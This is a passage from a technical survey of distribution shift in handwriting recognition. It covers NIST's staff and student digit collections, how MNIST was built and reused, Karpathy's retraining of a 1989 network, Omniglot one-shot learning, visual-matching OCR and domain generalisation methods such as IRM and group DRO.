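| Trained on students (TD1) | 3.5% (0.3) | 3.8% (0.5) |

The paper's abstract gives 3.5 per cent for both results in the bottom row. Using that figure would slightly overstate how much the students' data contributed.

The staff-trained classifier's error rate was 1.7 per cent on staff digits and 6.8 per cent on student digits, a rise of 5.1 points. Training on other students' digits instead reduced the error on student digits to 3.8 per cent, recovering 3.0 of those points. Since each average covers ten blocks, the standard error of this gain is only about 0.2 points. The algorithm and test digits were the same in both cases, so the gain came from the training data.

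The other 2.1 points are the difference between 3.8 and 1.7 per cent, the error rates when the training writers matched the test writers. This difference reflects harder and more varied writing. It does not measure how much data can help in total, because more students' forms might have reduced the 3.8 per cent further.

The size of the training sets cannot explain the result. Both sets came from 450 writers, although the students' set had about 10 per cent more digits because more of them remained after NIST's preparation. If those extra digits had caused the gain, training on the students' set should also have improved the results on staff digits, but it made them worse.

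### Variety, and why the loss ran in one direction

Grother also measured how varied the digits were without relying on a classifier's errors. Each point in an image had the value +1 or −1, depending on whether it was ink or paper. The variance at a point is 0 if it has the same value in every image, and 1 if it is ink in half the images and paper in the rest. The total variance over all 1,024 points was 576 for the staff's digits and 637 for the students', about 11 per cent more.

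This variety made the algorithm less suited to the students' digits than to the staff's. Accounting for 75 per cent of the variance took 70 patterns for the students' digits and 43 for the staff's. The classifier kept 48 numbers for each image, so it discarded more information about the students' writing. Some of the remaining 2.1 points may therefore be due to the algorithm, and Grother suggests that a fuller description of each image would help with the students' digits.

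The staff-trained classifier did much worse on students than on staff, but the student-trained classifier did about equally well on both groups. Its error rates were 3.5 and 3.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grother infers that the students' collection contains the staff's styles as well as others that the staff rarely used. Crossed sevens, which were far more common among the students, fit this explanation. The divergence in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues has the same value in both directions, so no one could have predicted from it alone which group would make the better training set.

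On staff digits, however, the classifier trained on the broader student data had an error rate of 3.5 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the staff-trained one. A plausible reason is that the students' examples covered more styles, so fewer of them were close to any particular neat digit. An untidy student digit might also be close to a neat digit with a different label.

Which training set is better therefore depends on who will write the forms. If a share p of the digits comes from people who write like the students and the rest from people who write like the staff, the expected error rates in per cent are

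trained on staff: 1.7 + 5.1p,

trained on students: 3.5 + 0.3p.

The two training sets give equal error rates when p = 1.8/4.8, or 37.5 per cent. Below that share, the narrower set gives fewer errors. An office could also train on both groups together, which Grother did not try.

### What else differed between the collections

The two collections differed in how NIST extracted the digits as well as in who wrote them. NIST used software to cut each form into separate characters, and the older program it used for SD3 failed more often, mainly where characters touched. Each group of 500 forms could have yielded 65,000 digits, but NIST obtained 53,449 from the staff's forms (82 per cent) and 58,646 from the students' (90 per cent). If the lost digits were mostly untidy ones, SD3 looks neater than the staff's handwriting was. For this reason Grother concludes only that the digits in SD3 are cleaner,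 and leaves open whether the staff wrote more neatly.

Both explanations place the problem in the training data. If the writers were the cause, someone would have to collect forms from other people, but if the software was the cause, NIST could have recovered the missing digits from forms it already had. Grother proposed reprocessing the SD3 forms with the newer program. *NIST Special Database 19. NIST Handprinted Forms and Characters Database* (Grother, 2008) describes a collection that includes the forms of 3,600 writers as well as 810,000 separate characters, so the material for such a test is available.

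NIST also labelled the collections differently. According to *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992), one laboratory worker spent about six months checking the SD3 characters individually. NIST's recogniser labelled the TD1 characters first, and people then looked at screens of up to 1,024 images with the same label and marked the ones that seemed wrong. A shape that could be a 4 or a 9 is easier to accept as a 4 when hundreds of fours surround it. Some ambiguous digits in TD1 may therefore have kept the recogniser's label, which would favour similar recognisers.

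The paper argues that, because of such ambiguities, an error rate on isolated characters means little unless people have read the same images. In the conference report, one person classified the first 10,000 digits of TD1 without knowing their labels and got 1.57 per cent wrong, so illegible digits cannot account for most of the student-trained classifier's 3.8 per cent error.

Grother repeated the experiment with capital and small letters, and the results support one of his findings and weaken another. He tested both training sets on both groups of writers. In all six comparisons, including the two for digits, training on the same group as the test writers gave the lower error. For letters, the advantage ranged from 2.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The students' digits had seemed to cover the staff's, but their letters did not. For capitals, training on the other group gave almost the same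 error for both groups, 19.4 per cent on students and 19.3 per cent on staff. The staff's letters also had the higher total variance, yet the staff-trained classifier had a lower error on staff capitals than the student-trained one had on student capitals. Total variance is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard a collection is to read.

The main experiment used only one type of classifier. The results might differ for a multilayer perceptron, because it is weak on rare patterns such as crossed sevens. Grother and Candela (1993), in *Comparison of Handprinted Digit Classifiers*, compared neighbour methods, perceptrons and several other types, but took both the training and test digits from SD3. Their results rank the classifiers on staff handwriting but don't show whether a change of writers affects them all equally.

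Grother also had not tuned his classifier for the lowest possible error. He regarded the differences between the four results as informative and the absolute values as irrelevant. The 3.0-point gain is 44 per cent of the original error, whereas Kodak's and AEG's changes removed about 15 per cent of theirs. The companies' systems began with fewer errors, and neither company is known to have added students' handwriting, so their smaller gains do not contradict Grother's, but they make it unwise to expect a 3-point gain from better data in every system.

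### How MNIST mixed the two groups

The participants in the 1992 conference asked NIST to split TD1 so that they could train on some of the students' digits. They also wanted two kinds of test, one on data from the same distribution as the training data and one on data from a different distribution. Christopher Burges of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who helped compile these requests, later made MNIST with Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes. MNIST splits the students' digits as the participants had asked, but it provides only a test on data from the same distribution.

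*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how MNIST was made. The makers put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, which gave each set nearly 30,000 digits. They then added digits written by staff until each set had 60,000. They shrank every digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a 28-by-28 image. Finally, they reduced the test set to 10,000 digits, possibly because the computers of the time handled larger sets slowly.

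This changed the training data and the test data together. The training set gained the coverage that SD3 had lacked, and the test no longer measured how well a model reads a new group of writers. A low error on MNIST means that a model can read the handwriting of new people from the same mixture of staff and students. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls MNIST highly influential and notes that the best models now misread only a few pathological test digits. Those models could still be much less accurate on a third group of writers, because MNIST does not include one.

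The overall error rate also hides differences between the two groups of writers in the test set. Of the 10,000 test digits, 5,001 come from students and 4,999 from only 48 Census employees, whose clean digits add little to the total error. A hypothetical model that misread 1.4 per cent of the students' digits and 0.2 per cent of the employees' would have an overall error rate of about 0.8 per cent on MNIST. Yadav and Bottou traced each digit to its writer, so researchers can now report separate error rates for the two groups.

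The reconstruction also showed that a rounding error in the original software had left MNIST's digits half a point off centre on average. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test set. Cleaning the training data can therefore increase the error if the inputs in use are not changed in the same way.

### Twenty-five years on the same test digits

Researchers had reported results on the same 10,000 test digits in hundreds of publications. If they kept methods that happened to work on those digits, their published error rates would be too low. The reconstruction made it possible to check this by recovering the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had never distributed. Yadav and Bottou trained several kinds of model on the usual training set and tested them on both sets of test digits.

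| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |

The last three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Every model did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but their ranking stayed the same except that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places. The difference between those two was too small to be meaningful in either test.

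The order is more stable than the error rates because all the models read the same digits. If the official set happens to contain many hard digits, they raise the error of both models in a comparison and largely cancel out. What matters is the digits that only one model misreads. Let a be the number that only the first model gets wrong and b the number that only the second gets wrong. The first model is worse, with 95 per cent confidence, if

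a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b).

In Yadav and Bottou's example, the first model misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and the second misreads 170, with a = 40 and b = 10. The difference of 30 is well above the required 12. After a correction for repeated testing, the conclusion would still hold in a series of up to 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the first model's own error rate would be uncertain by half a percentage point in each direction, too much to separate 2.0 from 1.7 per cent.

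Reuse of the test set may not explain the whole rise in error, because the official digits could also be slightly easier than the recovered ones by chance. Every model was tested on the same two sets, so their higher error rates on the recovered digits are not independent pieces of evidence.

Either way, the effect is small compared with that of changing the writers. The nearest-neighbour classifier's error rises by 0.24 points in the table, whereas Grother's neighbour classifier lost 5.1 points, about twenty times as much, when the writers changed from staff to students. The ratio is only approximate because the two classifiers used different descriptions of the images, but it supports Yadav and Bottou's conclusion that a shifting data distribution is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set. Their own experiment measured only the effect of reuse, because the recovered digits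 came from the same two groups of writers as the official ones.

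## Changing the algorithm and keeping the training data: digits and unfamiliar characters

Grother held the classifier fixed and changed the writers whose digits it learned from. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did the reverse, keeping the training examples and changing how the model learned from them. He used a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes. The experiment is small enough for students to repeat, using the notebooks in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

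### A 1989 network with modern training

The original network had about 9,760 adjustable weights. LeCun's team trained it on 7,291 digit images of 16 by 16 pixels, and it misclassified 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy believed that these images no longer existed, so he drew the same numbers of digits from MNIST and shrank them. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left unclear. His version misclassified 4.09 per cent of its test digits, and he used that figure as the baseline for all his later comparisons.

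He then updated the algorithm in four steps, keeping the 7,291 training images and the size of the network.

| Step | Test error | Change in points | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% | | |
| New measure of error | 4.38% | +0.29 | −12% |
| New optimisation procedure | 3.59% | −0.79 | 32% |
| Shifted training images | 2.19% | −1.40 | 56% |
| Dropout and new activation function | 1.59% | −0.60 | 24% |

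The old objective pushed the score of the correct digit towards 1 and all other scores towards −1. The new objective turns the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct digit. With this change, the network learned its training images perfectly but did slightly worse on the test. The new optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each weight and keeps the weights small. In the third step, Karpathy shifted the training images by up to one pixel horizontally or vertically. Dropout sets a random quarter of the signals entering one layer to zero during training, so that the network can't depend on a few of them.

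Together the four steps removed 61 per cent of the errors. Each step's share of that reduction applies only to this order, and Karpathy reports a single result for each step. The 0.29 points lost in the first step amount to about six digits, so the new objective may have made no real difference. It is also possible that the later steps worked only because of it. The gains also required more computation, because Karpathy raised the number of passes through the training images from 23 to 80. That would have extended training on the 1989 workstation from three days to almost twelve. More passes alone did not substantially improve the original version.

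Next he increased the training set to 50,000 MNIST digits, which gives all four combinations of data and algorithm.

| | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 algorithm | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern algorithm | 1.59% | 1.25% |

If the data are changed first, they account for 1.35 points of the total gain and the algorithm for 1.49. If the algorithm is changed first, it accounts for 2.50 points and the data for only 0.34. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives about 2.0 points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data. The 0.34 points correspond to about seven digits. By Yadav and Bottou's rule, a difference of seven is convincing only if there are at most 16 digits that exactly one of the two models misreads. Seven times as many examples therefore clearly helped the old algorithm but may have done little for the new one.

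An engineer today can get the four algorithmic changes from a free software library but would have to pay for 43,000 more labels. In 1989, LeCun's team could have paid people to label more digits, but nobody had yet developed those methods.

Newer methods were not always better at this scale. Karpathy also tried a small vision transformer, a more recent architecture, with about as many weights and calculations as the 1989 network, but it did not match the convolutional network.

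Karpathy's own conclusion puts less weight on either algorithms or data. After these changes he found few further gains without a larger network, which in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he argues that computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem have limited progress in the field for decades. His example is AlexNet, a network that greatly improved object recognition in photographs in 2012. He thinks LeCun would have recognised its architecture and training procedure in 1989, and gives much of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and storage larger. He also credits Google Image Search and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which helped to collect and clean the labelled photographs. His "infrastructure" therefore includes the means of producing training data, so the example does not separate the effect of compute from that of data.

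### Larger training sets made from the same digits

In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote that the most important practice is to make the training set as large as possible, and the next most important is to use a convolutional network. They enlarged MNIST by distorting its images rather than by collecting new handwriting.

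Their main method, elastic distortion, imitates small uncontrolled hand movements. The program first gives every point in an image a random horizontal and vertical displacement. It then averages these displacements over neighbouring points so that nearby parts of a stroke move together. Finally, it multiplies the displacements by a constant that sets the strength of the distortion and redraws the digit. Too little averaging breaks the image up into noise, and too much only moves the whole digit sideways. They also tried affine distortions, which shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole digit.

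| | No distortion | Affine | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The fully connected network was a perceptron with 800 units in its hidden layer. It had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, so rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way and retraining it would not change its results. A convolutional network detects small patterns of neighbouring pixels, which gives it an inductive bias suited to images.

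Whether distortion or the network made the larger difference depends on which results are compared. Elastic distortion lowered the error of the fully connected network by 0.9 points, and then switching to the convolutional network lowered it by another 0.3. The convolutional network was not reported without distortion, so the effects cannot be averaged over both orders of making the two changes. That average, the Shapley value, can be calculated for the four results that combine either network with affine or elastic distortion. It is 0.4 points for changing the network and 0.3 for changing from affine to elastic distortion. These differences are small, and the published error rates are rounded to a tenth of a point.

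In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) showed that a plain network could classify digits accurately without the convolutional design. They trained fully connected networks of different sizes and deformed all 60,000 training images again for each pass, so a network was rarely trained on the same image twice. A network with 1.34 million weights misclassified 0.49 per cent of the MNIST test digits. The largest, with 12.11 million weights, misclassified 0.35 per cent.

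Training the largest network took about 115 hours on a graphics card. An ordinary processor would have needed around six months, because the graphics card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms and software, but they expected the best future methods to combine both.

Their result shows that a large plain network with enough computation can match a better-designed smaller one on MNIST, but it does not establish that the large network is better. Simard's convolutional network misread about 40 of the 10,000 digits and theirs misread 35. Under Yadav and Bottou's rule, this difference would count as an improvement only if at most eight digits were misread by one network and not the other. The experiment also did not include a large network trained without deformed images, so it does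 not show how much the deformations contributed.

### Whether deformed images are data or algorithm

Deformation is a form of data augmentation, so it counts here as part of the algorithm. Simard and Cireşan both describe it as a way to get more training examples, but Simard and colleagues also say it adds "a-priori knowledge".

This knowledge can be specific. Cireşan's team rotated and slanted most digits by up to 15 degrees but limited ones and sevens to 7.5, because those two look alike.

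Counting deformation as data rather than as part of the algorithm can reverse an experiment's conclusion. In the order Karpathy made them, his changes reduced the error by 2.84 points in total. The algorithm accounts for 88 per cent of that gain if the one-point shifts count as part of the algorithm, but only 39 per cent if they count as data. For someone deciding what to pay for, the useful distinction is between the programming and computing time that deformation requires and the work of collecting and labelling new forms.

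Deforming existing images also cannot produce every kind of missing example. Elastic distortion can make a neat seven look untidy, but it cannot add a bar through the stem.

None of these digit experiments shows whether the changes help with unfamiliar handwriting, because all of them use MNIST's mixture of writers for both training and testing. An algorithm that makes fewer errors on MNIST might improve a lot, a little or not at all on a new group of writers. To show that a better algorithm can handle out-of-distribution inputs, researchers have to test it on characters that are not in the training data.

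### Learning a new character from one example

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. It records both the images and the pen movements. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used it to compare people and machines. The machines learned general features of handwriting from 964 characters in 30 alphabets and were then tested on characters from other alphabets.

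In the main task, a person or program sees one image of a new character and must find the same character among 20 that someone else has drawn. All 20 come from the same alphabet, which makes them harder to tell apart. Guessing gives an error rate of 95 per cent.

The researchers' model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a short procedure for drawing it. To create a new character, BPL chooses the number of strokes and builds each one from a library of small pen movements. It then sets where each stroke begins, for instance at the end of an earlier stroke or partway along it. The procedure for a capital T might be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts at its middle. To produce a particular drawing, BPL varies the strokes slightly, as a person's hand would, moves or stretches the whole character, and converts the pen's path into an image.

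For one character ψ, with M drawings θ₁ to θ_M and their images I₁ to I_M, the model gives the probability

P(ψ) × [P(θ₁ | ψ) × P(I₁ | θ₁)] × … × [P(θ_M | ψ) × P(I_M | θ_M)].

P(ψ) measures how plausible the character is, P(θ | ψ) how plausible a drawing is as a version of that character, and P(I | θ) how well the drawing fits the image. BPL learns the frequencies behind these probabilities from the 30 background alphabets, along with its library of pen movements and how much drawings of one character usually differ.

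To classify a character, BPL infers a few drawing procedures that could have produced the example image. It then adjusts each procedure to fit each of the 20 candidates and chooses the candidate that the adjusted procedures explain best. One example can be enough because the model has already learned how drawings of the same character normally differ.

BPL had an error rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 13.5 per cent for a convolutional network. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0 per cent. With five background alphabets instead of 30, BPL's error rate rose only to 4.3 per cent for one choice of alphabets and 4.0 per cent for another, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

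This comparison is the best evidence among the handwriting experiments that a different algorithm can succeed where others fail, but the training data was not quite the same. BPL learned from pen recordings as well as images, while the networks learned only from images. Some of BPL's advantage may come from the recordings, which show directly how a character divides into strokes. At test time, all the models received only images.

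Lake and colleagues also tested altered versions of BPL, which comes closer to a substitution test. A version that had to draw each character as a single stroke had an error rate of 14.0 per cent, about the same as the convolutional network's, so dividing characters into several strokes mattered a great deal to this model. Another version, without what BPL had learned about how drawings of the same character vary, had an error rate of 11.0 per cent. Since that knowledge came from the background alphabets, the second result is as much evidence for the value of the data as for the design.

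### Whether neural networks caught up

Machine learning researchers responded with meta-learning, which trains a network on thousands of small tasks like the one in the test. Each task gives the network one example each of a few background characters, and the network learns to match new drawings to the right example. This changes the training objective but adds no information about pens or strokes.

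Published error rates soon fell to a few per cent, but most came from an easier task, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and researchers trained on more background characters. They also quadrupled the number of characters by counting rotations of each one by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters. On that task, prototypical networks, a meta-learning method, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent.

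In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retrained prototypical networks for the original task, about three years after their first paper. The table gives error rates when all 20 characters come from one alphabet. An asterisk marks systems that also used deformed images. The column for five alphabets averages the error rates from two selections.

| | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters |
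|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | | |
| Siamese network | | | 8.0%* |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5%* |

On the original background characters, prototypical networks did no better than the plain convolutional network of 2015. Adding rotated characters to the background set reduced their error from 13.7 to 6.0 per cent. Much of the apparent progress from meta-learning therefore came from easier tests and more background characters. The recursive cortical network, whose design includes more knowledge of how parts form a whole, did better than the other networks on the original images, though not as well as BPL.

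The attentive recurrent comparator, which repeatedly compares parts of two images, made fewer errors than either BPL or people. A network without built-in knowledge of strokes can therefore do this task if it has enough varied examples. Lake and colleagues object that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a fair model should not need thousands of artificial characters. This objection matters for explaining how people learn, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants a working recogniser and can easily generate rotated characters.

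Deforming digits assumes that a digit tilted by a few degrees keeps its label, whereas rotating Omniglot characters assumes that a character turned by 90 degrees gets a new one. Both techniques add examples, but someone has to decide how to label the changed images.

By 2022, Sun, Tu and Guyon, in *OmniPrint*, considered the usual Omniglot tests nearly solved and offered a harder replacement. Recent figures support this view. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites a 2022 method that is 98.7 per cent accurate at choosing among 20 characters from one example of each. But these figures do not show that networks have matched BPL using the original background data. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work uses the easier task with mixed alphabets. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pooled all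 1,623 characters and split them again at random, which left 1,298 for training and allowed the same alphabet to appear in both training and test.

The belief that machines lack knowledge of how people write also persists. *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026) compares how well people and video-capable models read handwriting from the motion of writing. It suggests that the models do not understand the link between physical action and intent. That is possible, but people's longer experience with handwriting could also explain the difference.

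### Reading a new alphabet by matching

Classifying one isolated character is much easier than reading a line of text. A conventional text recogniser chooses from a fixed list of characters, so it cannot output a letter outside that list. *Adaptive Text Recognition through Visual Matching* (Zhang, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) removed this limit by changing the recogniser's design.

Their recogniser receives two images, the line to be read and a strip with one example of every character in the alphabet. The same network turns each position along both images into a list of numbers. The program then calculates the similarity of every position i in the strip to every position j in the line,

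S_ij = (g_i · x_j) / (|g_i| × |x_j|),

where g_i and x_j are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction. A second part of the network uses the widths of the characters to resolve unclear matches and then produces the text. To read another alphabet, a user supplies another strip and does not have to retrain anything.

The researchers first tested the recogniser on printed fonts in styles that the training set lacked. The table gives the percentage of characters that each system misread after training on 50 regular fonts, or on 200 fonts that also included bold, light and italic ones. Tesseract is a widely used program for reading printed documents.

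| | 50 fonts | 200 fonts |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract's design | 19.2% | 9.1% |
| Best conventional design with 50 fonts | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Matching, examples from a training font | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Matching, examples from the test font | 9.4% | 5.6% |

The third row gives the fairest comparison because the matching recogniser receives no characters from the unfamiliar font. With 50 fonts, replacing Tesseract's design with matching lowers the error by 9.4 points. Keeping Tesseract's design and training it on 200 fonts lowers it by 10.1 points. For these out-of-distribution inputs, the better algorithm and the broader data lowered the error by about the same amount, and each reduced the need for the other. The larger set had more styles but also four times as many lines, so part of its benefit could come from the quantity of data.

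Comparing images is not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the network that resolves unclear matches and read off the most similar characters instead, the error with 50 fonts rose from 9.4 to 49.0 per cent. The new design also changed which data were useful. Adding Omniglot alphabets to the training set reduced the error on English fonts from 5.6 to 3.5 per cent, because the recogniser can learn matching from any shapes. A conventional recogniser with a fixed English alphabet cannot use the extra alphabets.

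In the hardest test, the recogniser was trained on English fonts and 30 Omniglot alphabets, then tested on 20 other alphabets. It misread 7.9 per cent of the characters, or 1.8 per cent with the help of a language model. The conventional recognisers could not do this task at all. An English language model could correct many mistakes because the lines were English sentences with each letter replaced by a foreign character, but it would not help with text in the languages that really use those alphabets.

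The results on scanned historical books were less one-sided. Without a language model, the matching recogniser got 14.9 per cent of English words wrong, compared with 12.9 per cent for the best conventional one. With a language model, the matching recogniser had the lower error rate, at 8.0 per cent against 11.4 per cent. For French, Italian and Spanish, it could read accented letters from examples alone. A conventional recogniser caught up after further training on 5 to 16 well-chosen lines, depending on the language. When labels are that easy to obtain, collecting a few may be simpler than adopting a new design.

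General-purpose models still lack this kind of coverage for many scripts. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on printed text in 158 scripts, counting a sentence as correct if character errors were at most 5 per cent of its length. The best system on the Latin script read 95.3 per cent of sentences correctly. On 148 scripts that are rare on the web, no system got more than 7.7 per cent right, and models often answered in a more familiar script, such as Devanagari for Gujarati. The systems differed in design, but nearly all failed on the same scripts, and accuracy was broadly higher for scripts that were more common in training data.

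Kargaran and colleagues gave the systems no examples of the characters, so a model that had not been trained on a script had no way to learn what its signs meant. Adding a strip of examples at the time of use would supply that information, but it would change the deployment context as well as the algorithm. The strip might not be enough for scripts such as Khmer, in which signs stack and combine, since Zhang's team tested only Latin print and lines made from separate Omniglot characters.

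## Whether training methods built for distribution shift beat plain training

The makers of MNIST mixed staff and student handwriting so that the training and test sets would be alike. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that this kind of mixing throws information away. If the examples stay grouped by writer, an algorithm can check which patterns hold for every writer, a check that plain training does not make.

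Methods that do use the divisions belong to a field called domain generalisation. A domain is a set of examples from one source, such as a hospital or a group of writers, and the aim is to do well in a domain that supplied no training examples. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of this work and collected results for more than thirty algorithms.

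### What the methods assume

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues separates the main approaches. A program has to predict a quantity Y from two measurements, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise,

X₂ = Y + a little noise.

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance s, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Within a domain, the best linear prediction of Y is

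[1/(s + 1)] × X₁ + [s/(s + 1)] × X₂.

Plain training gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, so its predictions depend almost entirely on X₂. They fail when X₂ stops following Y, for example because the instrument measuring X₂ is stuck at a million. Predicting that Y equals X₁ gives a much larger squared error in training (10 and 20, instead of less than 1), but the broken instrument would not affect those predictions.

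Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find the surviving rule. It treats a model as a set of features computed from the input, followed by a classifier that turns the features into an answer. It then looks for features for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. X₂ fails this requirement because its best weight changes with s, whereas the best weight on X₁ alone is always 1. In practice the network minimises the sum, over the training domains, of

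error + λ × (slope)².

The slope is how fast the domain's error would change if all the model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. A nonzero slope means a different classifier would suit that domain better. The user has to choose λ, the weight on the penalty.

IRM assumes that some features keep a stable relation to the label and that the training domains differ enough to expose the unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it works for linear models under certain conditions, but their proof requires more domains as the number of parameters in the feature calculation grows. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, although two domains were enough in their experiments.

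Worst-group optimisation, also called group DRO, minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest average error, rather than the average error over all the data. It assumes that future inputs will be a mixture of the groups in the training data, in unknown proportions. It does not help in the example above because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, it amounts to plain training with different weights on the domains, and any such weighting still favours X₂.

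Other methods match the distributions of features across domains. A domain-adversarial network (DANN) contains a second network that predicts an example's domain from its features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction fail. CORAL, a simpler method, matches the means and covariances of the features. Successful matching reduces the divergence in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues but can leave λ large. Matching also assumes that useful features have the same distribution in every domain. In the example, X₁ varies more in one domain than in the other, so matching would discard the only useful measurement. Similarly, if one office receives more zeros than another, the features that identify zeros will be more common there, and matching will penalise them. A variant of DANN avoids this by comparing features only within each class.

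### Tests in which the assumptions hold

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red or green and trained networks to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict at most 75 per cent of them. Colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training domain and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test domain.

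Plain training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training but 17.1 per cent in the test, well below guessing. IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test. However, plain training on grey versions of the same images scored 73.0 per cent in the test. IRM is therefore useful when nobody knows which feature to remove, but anyone who knows that colour is misleading can remove it and do better with plain training.

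The advantage of methods built for distribution shift depends on how strong the misleading feature is. In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) varied the share of flipped labels in an experiment where colour was the misleading feature. Below 10 per cent, shape predicted the training labels better than colour did, and plain training did well while Creager's own invariant method failed. Above 20 per cent, colour was the better predictor, and the invariant methods outperformed plain training. However, Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM can deteriorate sharply when the misleading correlation is very strong.

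Worst-group optimisation has produced larger gains in experiments where the groups were known. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, so a model could score well on average by recognising the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the rare group was blond men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

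| | Plain training | Worst-group | Plain, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A large network can fit every training example, which brings its training error close to zero in every group, so the two objectives barely differ. Stopping early prevents the perfect fit, and the choice of objective then affects which examples the network gets wrong. On CelebA, the new objective alone did not change worst-group accuracy and early stopping alone lowered it by 16 points, but together they raised it by 47. Testing each change separately would have missed this gain. The combination lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points compared with full plain training.

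These gains required someone to name the misleading feature in advance and record it for every training example. The group labels are additional training data, so the results do not measure the effect of the objective alone. Creager's method uses a plainly trained model to find groups automatically. In one experiment, it performed almost as well without the labels as worst-group optimisation did with them.

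### The same conditions for every method

Published comparisons of training methods often changed other things as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test in which nine methods, including plain training, used the same networks, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts. Its seven image collections include the coloured digits, rotated digits, and pictures of objects whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one.

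Tuning was the hardest part to make fair. Every method has settings, such as λ in IRM, and someone must choose them without seeing the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to do this. In the first, they chose the settings that did best on held-out examples from the training domains. In the second, they left out each training domain in turn and chose the settings that did best on the omitted ones. In the third, they used data from the hidden domain, which a real user could not do, only to show how much better tuning might help. For each method and hidden domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

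The table gives the average accuracy over the seven collections for plain training and five of the other methods. MMD is another way of matching features.

| | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on omitted domains | Tuned on hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
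| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

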